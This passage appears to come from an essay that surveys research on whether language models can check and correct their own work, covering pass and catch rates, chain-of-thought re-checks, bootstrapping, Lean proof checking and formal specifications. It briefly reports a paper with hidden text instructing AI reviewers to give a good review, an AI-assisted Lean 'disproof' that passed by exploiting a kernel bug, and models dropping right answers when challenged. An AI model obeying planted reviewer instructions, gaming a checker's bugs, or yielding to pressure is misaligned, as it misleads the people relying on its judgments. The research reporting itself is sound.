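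For the repair test, the researchers supplied the location of the mistake. The software deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write the step again, up to eight times, until it came out differently, and let the model finish from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers and made up to 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22%, so knowing the location helped. The model never had to explain or even see its mistake, so "can correct" here means that another attempt from the right place often succeeds.

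### Rejecting right answers

A poor self-check doesn't always approve the answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solve problems and criticize its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced the critic with a program that always judges correctly whether a solution is valid.

They chose tasks for which such programs exist. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the task is to plan moves to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with the actions and facts replaced by unrelated words. The first four columns of figures give the share of 100 problems solved, and the last two describe GPT-4 as a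 verifier.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Program says only right or wrong | Same prompt up to 25 times, program picks | Pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% | 79% | 90% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% | 4% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% | 85% | 81% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 3% | 99% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions, so its high catch rate on invalid ones means little. If its verdicts were unrelated to correctness, the share of valid solutions it passed and the share of invalid solutions it caught would sum to 1. They sum to about 0.98 for graph colouring and 1.02 for Mystery Blocksworld, so the verdicts carried almost no information. The sum is 1.66 for Blocksworld, the only task where self-critique helped.

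The Game of 24 doesn't fit this pattern, because the rates sum to 1.69 and self-critique still didn't help. One reason may be that Stechly and colleagues measured the rates on 1,000 puzzles, most of them easier than the 100 in the main test. Another may be that the retry formula assumes a fresh start every time, but each new attempt followed a record of all the earlier attempts and critiques, and the critiques contained many errors.

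Stechly and colleagues use these results against the argument, drawn from the theory of computation, that checking is easier than solving. That argument concerns procedures that follow a problem's rules. The researchers suspect that language models do something closer to retrieving familiar text, in which case the problem's difficulty may not matter. Their results on the two versions of Blocksworld support this view. The logic is the same in both, yet GPT-4 accepted 85% of valid plans with the ordinary words and 3% with the substituted ones.

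They also argue that the content of the critiques hardly matters, because repeating the same prompt and letting the program choose among the answers did as well as most kinds of feedback. They discuss only briefly an exception, Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program described the first error in each plan, compared with 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong.

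A model can also abandon right answers under mild pressure. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Across seven tasks and five wordings, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. After "Are you sure?" alone, they changed 27% of their answers and accuracy fell by 8 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?" they changed 57% and accuracy fell by 23 points. The second wording tests deference to a user more than self-checking, since it supplies an opinion.

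Laban and colleagues report the changes separately for right and wrong first answers.

| Model (2023) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 30% | −6 points |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 10% | 13% | −6 points |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 52% | −22 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 80% | −20 points |
| Claude 2 | 53% | 70% | −25 points |

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. If we treat a changed answer as a rejected one, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 90% and a catch rate of 30%. These rates sum to 1.20, so the retry formula predicts that accuracy should rise, but it fell.

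The explanation is that revising an answer is riskier than discarding it and starting afresh. In a yes/no task, changing a right answer always makes it wrong. With p as the share of first answers that are right, revision loses p(1−s) and gains (1−p)c, so it helps only if

c / (1−s) > p / (1−p).

GPT-4's first answers were 88.4% right on average, so it would have had to change wrong answers 7.6 times as often as right ones to keep its score from falling. It changed wrong answers only about three times as often. The formula predicts a loss of 5.7 points, close to the measured 6.4, and some of the difference probably arises because several tasks had four options, so a changed answer could still be wrong. The required ratio rises with the accuracy of the first answers. A model whose score falls after self-correction may therefore still be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but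 not well enough to justify changing them.

### Re-checks in long chains of thought

Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models from 2025, ranging from 7 billion parameters to the 685 billion of DeepSeek-R1-0528, on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model produced 3,427 solutions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the chains of thought and marked every line that stated an answer, right or wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. A program compared each marked answer with the correct one. Kang and colleagues treat everything between one stated answer and the next as a reflection.

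More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflections took up 17 to 48% of the text, depending on the model, yet final answers were only about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per problem on MATH500, the easiest set, and about four times on the AIME competition problems.

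Reinforcement learning did little to change this in two pairs of models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after training. It made first answers 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate, but increased the contribution of later reflections by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, some of the training methods described earlier target the checks.

This method covers only what happens after a model has stated an answer to the whole problem. *Self-Verification Dilemma* looks at checks on intermediate results too, in four models from 2025. GPT-5 labelled each line of the chains of thought in three stages:

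1. It decided whether the line monitored or revised the model's own reasoning. Often about a third of the lines did.
2. It separated changes of strategy, called rethinks, from re-checks of something already stated. For Qwen3-8B, re-checks made up 40 to 58% of these lines.
3. It decided whether a re-check had exposed a real mistake and replaced it with something right.

By this count, about 85 to 95% of re-checks were confirmatory. A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the reflective lines and agreed with GPT-5 on 89% of them. The expert found 54 corrective re-checks and 428 confirmatory ones, so about one in nine fixed a mistake. This share is well above the one in Kang and colleagues' data, probably because models often fix small slips before they state an answer.

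### Cutting the re-checks out

If most re-checks are useless, removing them should do little harm. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognize a stated answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it gave one. In a less strict version, a second small model predicted from the problem alone whether reflection might help, and if so, let Qwen3-8B continue to its third answer.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. When a classifier detects a sentence that starts a re-check, the software inserts a statement that the result needs no further checking. The selective version first looks up the 30 most similar re-checks in a store of earlier ones and intervenes only if more than 80% of them changed nothing.

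Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, target a narrower class, self-affirmation reflections, which are re-checks that affirm earlier content, usually after a correct step. They used Qwen2.5-72B to identify these reflections in solutions by a small DeepSeek model, and its accuracy on a hand-labelled set was 81%. The DeepSeek model tended to assign a lower probability to the opening words of these reflections, such as "Wait", than to the opening words of other reflections. They therefore blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold.

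| Intervention | Model (2025) | Text saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 30% | −3.8 points |
| Stop at the first or third answer (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 25% | −2.9 points |
| Interrupt every re-check (*Self-Verification Dilemma*) | Qwen3-8B | 11% | −1.4 points |
| Interrupt re-checks that look useless (*Self-Verification Dilemma*) | Qwen3-8B | 9% | +0.5 points |
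| Block hesitant uses of "wait" (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | 8% | −0.6 points |

Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer raised its error rate by only 3.8 points, from 15.3% to 19.1%, but that is a quarter more errors. It did more damage than interrupting the re-checks alone, possibly because it also cut off any later change of strategy. Interrupting every re-check lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points for all three models in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. Interrupting only the unpromising ones left accuracy within a point of the original. So a minority of re-checks are useful, and surface features of the text give some indication of which ones.

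Liu and colleagues cut the text by 8 to 19% across five models, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points either way. They chose the thresholds for each model after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. At higher thresholds accuracy sometimes fell further, because blocking "wait" also removes reflections that would have found an error.

### Repeating the original failure

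Reflection may look better or worse on mathematics problems than it does elsewhere, because they have a single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a task with many acceptable answers. Each model had to supply four items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. Every item needed an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, a single correct answer and no overlap with published items. The models invented the questions in one version of the task and looked for existing trick questions from outside the test in the other.

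Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of them objected. For each failed item, the original model explained why it had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first attempt.

The 85% figure needs a baseline, because a few kinds of failure were so common that many repeats would occur by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that random draws from the same mix of failures would match the original 75% of the time. The excess over chance is therefore about 11 points, which is real but much less dramatic than 85%. In their comparison of strategies, a plain instruction to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice, so much of the improvement may come from trying again.

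In one example, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was widely shared and not part of the test. The riddle is one of the test's standard items. After the item failed, the model gave the same justification and proposed the riddle again. The check was circular because the model approved the riddle based on the same false belief that had led to the mistake.

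Outside judges flagged the failures, so the experiment mostly tests repair. It complicates Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that models can correct errors once they are told where the errors are. In that study's puzzles, retrying from the point of the error was often enough to fix it, but here the models retried with the same misunderstanding of the rules. The judges' verdicts also agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

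### When confirmation is the right result

The main reply to the sceptics is that re-checking a right answer should confirm it. The share of re-checks that confirm depends on how often the model was right initially and how many times it checks, as well as on how well it catches errors. If a model always answered correctly and checked perfectly, every re-check would confirm its answer.

The labels in *Self-Verification Dilemma* don't show whether a re-check confirmed a result because it was right or because the check missed an error. GPT-5's instructions count three outcomes as confirmatory: confirming a right result, reaffirming a wrong one and failing to notice an error. If all 428 confirmatory re-checks in the human-labelled sample concerned right results, the 54 corrections would mean a catch rate of 100%. If 54 of the 428 had reaffirmed a mistake, the catch rate would be 50%.

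Kang and colleagues report the accuracy of first and final answers for each set of problems, which allows a better estimate. The difference between the two is the share of answers the model corrected minus the share it changed from right to wrong. Together with the average number of stated answers, these accuracies also show how large the corrective share could have been. The last column below gives the share of re-checks that would be corrective if Qwen3-8B had fixed every wrong first answer, once each, and still re-checked as often as it did.

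| Problems (Qwen3-8B) | First answers wrong | Final answers wrong | Errors removed | Re-checks per solution | Highest possible corrective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.8% | 2.6% | 67% | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| AMC | 8.4% | 7.2% | 14% | 4.8 | 1.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.3% | 19.7% | 28% | 5.1 | 5.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 17.9% | 2% | 3.3 | 5.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 29.2% | 9% | 2.7 | 11.8% |

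On MATH500, even a perfect checker would have had a corrective share of only 1.3%. Qwen3-8B's net gain was about 0.9% of its re-checks, which was enough to remove two thirds of its errors. The reported figure of "less than 2%" is therefore compatible with very good checking on MATH500, but not on the AIME problems, where the corrective share could have reached 6 to 12% and the model removed less than a tenth of its errors.

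DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest model in the study, shows the same split. It removed two thirds of its errors on MATH500 but only 3 to 4% of those on the AIME sets. The sceptics seem to be right only about the hard problems, where a check would be most valuable. One would expect this if a model can catch slips in methods it has mastered but not flaws in its understanding of a problem.

The 5.2-point improvement on MATH500 may be overstated. Human review found that about 6% of the marked answers were faulty, a rate similar in size to the improvement itself. If a first answer was misread and a later one was read properly, the change would count as a correction. Some first answers may also have been passing guesses rather than final answers.

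A more direct measure of correction is the chance that the next stated answer is right when the current one is wrong. Kang and colleagues report this only for small models they fine-tuned (versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B), and it was between 4 and 6%. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data didn't raise the rate. These models got more than half of the problems wrong, so they probably couldn't have fixed many of their errors.

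This reply applies less to the earlier experiments because several of them separate right answers from wrong ones. PaLM 2 approved nearly all of its flawed solutions when it read them whole, and GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid graph colourings. But those models date from 2023. The share of checks that confirm will also tend to rise as models improve, even if their checking improves, because better solvers make fewer errors for the checks to find. For the strongest models of December 2026, a share of 95% or 99% would therefore mean very little unless we also knew how accurate the checked claims were.

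Counting changed answers is a particularly poor way to look for circular arguments. Suppose a model writes the faulty isosceles proof, re-reads it and concludes again that the base angles are equal. Kang and colleagues' method would count this as confirming a right answer, the most harmless outcome in their scheme. GPT-5's instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* mention flawed arguments as well as wrong values, but they also treat any check that leaves the conclusion unchanged as unsuccessful. A re-check that exposed the circularity and replaced the proof with a sound one would reach the same conclusion, so it could also be counted as a confirmation.

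## The case for outside evidence

Re-checking a claim supports it only if the check could have failed. If the check relies on the same assumption as the claim, it will keep passing however often the model runs it. On one view, the only remedy is evidence that the model didn't produce, such as the output of a program, a document from elsewhere or the result from a proof checker. Philosophers have debated a similar problem since 2000, using the example of a driver who concludes that a fuel gauge is accurate from the gauge's own readings.

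### Testing a gauge by its own readings

Jonathan Vogel gives the example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, though she has never tested it. She reasons as follows.

1. The gauge reads full, so the tank is full.
2. The gauge reads full and the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time.
3. The same reasoning shows that the gauge was right on every other occasion.
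4. A gauge that is right every time is reliable.

This is called bootstrapping. Vogel was objecting to reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. If the gauge works, reliabilism seems to permit every step of Roxanne's reasoning, so she comes to know that the gauge is reliable without ever looking in the tank. Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) extended the objection to any theory that allows a source to give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

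The test is worthless because its result doesn't depend on the gauge. A working gauge and one stuck on full would both score 100%. As a verifier, the test has a pass rate of 1 and a catch rate of 0, so passing it doesn't change the odds that the gauge works.

James Van Cleve replied in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003) that we should put up with easy knowledge, because the alternative is worse. If we had to establish a source's reliability before learning anything from it, we would need a second source to check the first, then a third to check the second, and we could never begin. Hilary Kornblith (2009) defended reliabilism differently, arguing that bootstrapping is an unreliable process because it would also lead us to judge a broken gauge reliable.

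Neither reply makes Roxanne's test better at finding a broken gauge. But Van Cleve's point also applies to outside evidence. If Roxanne lowers a dipstick into the tank, she has to trust the dipstick. She still gains a second source that is unlikely to be wrong in the same way as the first. The programs that judged GPT-4's puzzle solutions for Stechly and colleagues were a second source of this kind.

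Unlike the gauge, a language model can give a different answer when it solves a problem a second time, so solving it again catches slips that the model doesn't make every time. The claim that only outside evidence can help is therefore too strong for errors in general, but it is much more plausible for errors the model makes consistently, such as Kimi K3's misreading of a material parameter.

### Running the program

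Running a program shows what it does, which a model reading its own code can only predict. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to wait for a database to start. The script was supposed to extract the database's name from a longer address, but it took part of the host's address instead. When the agent tried the script's method on a full address, the database software returned an error that no database called "db:5432" existed. The agent's false belief about its script could not influence that error. But the agent chose which address to try, and a different choice might have hidden the fault.

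Luo and colleagues measured how well such checks work for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Language models read the record of each run, found the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, and noted what the agent concluded from its later checks. Software then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's evaluator on the result. The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases.

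| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error (catch rate) | 61% | 49–72% |
| Right solutions that passed the check (pass rate) | 90% | 87–93% |
| Reported errors in solutions that really were wrong | 93% | 85–99% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49% | 24–76% |

The tasks were hard, and the averages imply that about 31% of the first complete solutions were right. Passing the check raised the chance of being right to 52%. With the same pass and catch rates, if an agent's first solutions were right 80% of the time, about 90% of those that passed would be right.

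Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last. This is far more than the reasoning models in Kang and colleagues' study gained after their first answers, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Agents that repaired more of their detected errors also had much higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). That doesn't show that repair explains the difference between good and bad agents, because successful repairs count towards final accuracy and a more capable agent should both repair more errors and have higher final accuracy.

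The researchers also tried to teach better checking. A weaker model from the Qwen3.5 family wrote a solution, and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. They trained the weaker model to imitate only the stronger model's part. This raised its success rate by 10 to 17 points, which was 4 to 9 points more than training it to imitate solutions the stronger model wrote from start to finish.

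### Where the expected result comes from

A test compares what a program does with what it should do, and running the program shows only what it does. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, agents often failed to test properly for what the program should do. (Finite element programs calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces.) Of the 249 failed runs, 73% had tests that left important cases uncovered, and 70% relied on generic consistency checks. A check that the forces on a structure balance, for instance, can pass even if the program has the material's stiffness wrong. In 71 of the failed runs (29%), the tests were circular, meaning that they shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the program. A run could have more than one of these faults. Circular tests were therefore a substantial part of the problem, but more often the agents had not tested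 the thing that was wrong.

Hamdi and colleagues also measured programming and testing separately, using 15 models on 17 tasks without letting them run anything. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected programs with known faults. The model that was best at programming wrote correct code in 87.1% of trials, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. A different model was best at testing, and 82.6% of its tests succeeded.

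These results suggest having one agent do the work and another test it. In an exploratory trial, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% with separate agents, compared with at most 78.8% for agents that tested their own work. Separation may not explain the whole difference, because a second agent also adds computation and a fresh reading of the task. If both agents are language models, they can still misread the same sentence in the same way, so a second model's evidence is more independent than self-checking but less independent than a dipstick reading.

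### Looking things up

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents and reads them, can correct false beliefs that rethinking alone would not reveal. In the population example, a census table would show that the figure for Texas is wrong.

The model still has to judge whether the document is sound. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The papers were real and the model may have described them accurately, but other scientists had already found them unreliable. A document can also contain text meant to influence the model's judgment. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction to AI reviewers, in tiny text that matched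 the colour of a graph.

Not everything on the internet is independent of language models, either. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. According to Retraction Watch, they noted that the rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. If a model invents a reference, a person publishes it, and another model retrieves it, the second model seems to have outside support for the first model's guess. This makes retrieval weakest on obscure questions, where there may be few other sources.

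### Why a Lean theorem cannot cite itself

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one most used with language models. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every inference. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". The kernel's check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how confident it was.

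Lean's kernel checks each proof against the definitions and theorems it has already accepted, and only then adds the new theorem to them. A proof therefore can't cite its own theorem, and two theorems can't be used to prove each other. Lean does let authors write proofs that appear to call themselves, as in mathematical induction, but only if each call concerns a smaller case, so the chain ends.

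Lean also deals with line 3 of the faulty isosceles proof, which the premise-checking methods could let through as established knowledge, because it requires a proof that the base angles are equal. A model could cite the base-angle theorem from Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. That wouldn't be circular, because the library's proof rests on earlier results, but it wouldn't be the argument a geometry exercise requires. Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms but doesn't restrict how the author proves it.

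The author can still introduce circularity through the assumptions they give the kernel or the statement they have it prove. In the table, A is "the triangle is isosceles" and B is "its base angles are equal", and the goal is to prove that A implies B.

| What the author writes | Lean's response | How a reader can find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of "A implies B" that cites itself | Rejects it | Lean reports an error |
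| A new axiom, "A implies B", and a proof that cites the axiom | Accepts it | List the axioms behind the proof |
| A proof of "A and B together imply B" | Accepts it | Read the theorem's hypotheses |
| A proof of "A implies B", with B defined as something weaker | Accepts it | Read the definitions |

Added axioms are the easiest of these to find. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a proof depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Like an added axiom, VeriCoT's common-sense premises can assume what should be proved, since its solver tests only whether they are consistent and sufficient.

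The list of axioms doesn't show when a hypothesis contains the conclusion. The third row of the table gives Gautreau's diagnosis of the isosceles proof, which in Lean is a valid theorem that needs no axioms. The extra hypothesis is visible in that theorem's statement, but an author can also put it in a definition. If "isosceles" means "having two equal sides and two equal base angles", the theorem still reads as it should, but its proof is trivial.

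Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a tool called Comparator that guards against added axioms and altered statements. One file fixes the theorem to be proved, another contains the proof, and a settings file names the permitted axioms. The protection depends on the first file stating the theorem correctly, so if a model writes that file as well, someone still has to read it.

### A formal statement and the intended one

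Mistakes in a formal statement are easy to make, and some make the statement false. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

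Some statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions, and thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it.

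This reasoning is better than Roxanne's, though it may look similar. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the theorem would have been false, and the attempt to prove it should have failed. The proof is therefore good evidence against such omissions. It is no evidence against a definition that covers groups it shouldn't, because a broader definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

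A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish proving a fixed statement, by any proof that Lean accepts, from translating a whole text, arguments included, without changing its meaning. They argue that no algorithm can do such translation reliably in general, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem. They also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

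If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved despite such a mismatch. But the mismatch matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the written reasoning is circular. A model could present the faulty isosceles proof alongside a sound Lean proof of the same theorem, and Lean would verify only the second.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. On average, a result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In the release notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

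OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The Xena Project confirms that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

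This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors. All three withdrawals go back to one error, and since 55% of the papers had no Lean code, an error in a randomly chosen paper would miss the formalized ones 55% of the time. The way Lean works is a better reason for confidence, because the kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. The two dependent papers also show a limit of checking each piece of work separately, since their own reasoning could have been flawless even though they assumed a wrong result.

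A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Of 290 results with Lean code, the Xena Project counts about 38 in which the code doesn't even state the main theorem. In one paper, the model presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

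The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many such counterexamples exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

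Smaller projects have the problem too. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

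de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression in the proof. Nanoda did inspect it, but an older version had a different bug that let this particular expression through. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if both are up to date. Paulson is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel.

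Both are partly right. Two kernels with separate bugs will rarely fail on the same ordinary proof, but a model searching for anything that passes may find an unusual expression that both wrongly accept. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design, much as a program and its tests can share a misreading of the requirements.

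Lean's developers fixed the bug within days and have since added more kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a certain form of set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Each new checker makes an undetected error less likely, but the last one still has to be trusted on other grounds, which is Van Cleve's regress in practice.

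### Who writes the specification

In mathematics, people usually agree on what the theorem should state. This is harder in software, because a request such as "fix the histogram" has no formal statement until someone writes one. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. For each report, they produced a formal specification of the correct behaviour and a proof that a repaired program meets it.

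In one of these reports, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the picture from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program that drew an enormous frame around a tiny picture could be proved correct.

A language model wrote the specifications. While doing so it could see the correct repair, the faulty code and the tests that people had written for the original benchmark. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks, including these:

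- The original faulty program must fail to meet the specification, and so must most versions of the correct program with one small change.
- Other language models look for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the real repaired code, which would mean that it is too strict or simply wrong.
- They also try to write an incorrect program that meets the specification, which would mean that it is too weak.

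Language models both wrote the specifications and did much of the auditing. The process avoids circularity mainly because the auditors had to produce concrete counterexamples that a program could test, and because people supplied the correct repair and the tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what someone informally wanted. Their proofs also rest on assumptions about the parts of the software that the repair leaves alone, and they tested those assumptions on many inputs but didn't prove them.

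They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, to repair the bugs. It resolved 85.0% of them with no formal specification and 95.1% with the correct one, which cut its failures by two thirds. When it had to write its own specification and prove its program against that, it did no better than with no specification. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden, human-written test still failed on some other input.

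The benefit therefore came from the content of the correct specification, not from the act of proving. Some of it may have come from information missing from the bug report, since whoever wrote the specification had seen the right answer, although Ma and colleagues did screen the specifications for leaked details of the repair. A model that misunderstands a bug report can write the misunderstanding into its specification and then rigorously prove that its program conforms, which is the same mistake Kimi K3 made with tests.

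Only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote for itself passed the audit. Those that failed usually specified only part of the required behaviour, like the frame that only had to contain the points. Ma and colleagues also report that 92% of the specifications from unresolved bugs and 51% of those from resolved ones failed. These figures and the 56% can't all describe the same set, because if at least 51% failed in both groups, fewer than half passed overall. On either count, roughly half of the specifications were inadequate, and the proof checker could not detect this.

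## Do models accept their own errors more readily than others'?

Self-checks often approve wrong answers, but this doesn't show that models favour their own work. Suppose a model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people, checks the figure and accepts it. There are three possible explanations:

- The model is lenient to everyone. It would accept most wrong figures, whoever wrote them.
- The model is lenient to its own work, which is the own-error effect. It would have questioned the same figure in someone else's text.
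- The model lacks the knowledge to do better. It believes the figure, so it would accept it from anyone and write it again if asked afresh. It might still reject a different wrong figure.

The right remedy depends on why a model accepts its own errors. Hiding the draft while the model answers separate checking questions, as Chain-of-Verification does, could stop it from favouring its own work, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Nor can a test that an agent bases on the same assumption as its program.

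### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to an error in the user's message with how they continue after the same error in their own turn. When the user's message contains the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" followed by "The answer is 3", a model typically objects that the answer is 2. If "The answer is 3" is in the model's own turn instead, the model may stop without correcting the error.

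Tsui tested 14 open models from 2024 and 2025 that developers had not trained to reason at length. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models went on to reach the right answer.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 word problems with a planted mistake | 88% | 18% | 80% |
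| 448 harder problems with real model errors | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of two rates: how often models correct errors in their own responses, and how often they correct the same errors in a user's message. On the word problems, these rates averaged 18% and 88%, which gives a blind spot of about 80%. Across all models and questions, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that average by 89.3%, to roughly 7%.

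General leniency can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both positions. Missing knowledge can't explain it either, because the models could correct the error when a user made it. But the gap doesn't prove that models favour their own answers. In the own-turn condition, the model has just finished an answer and nobody has asked it to check, so it may stop without judging the answer. The success of "Wait" fits this explanation. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears, and claims only an effect of conversational role.

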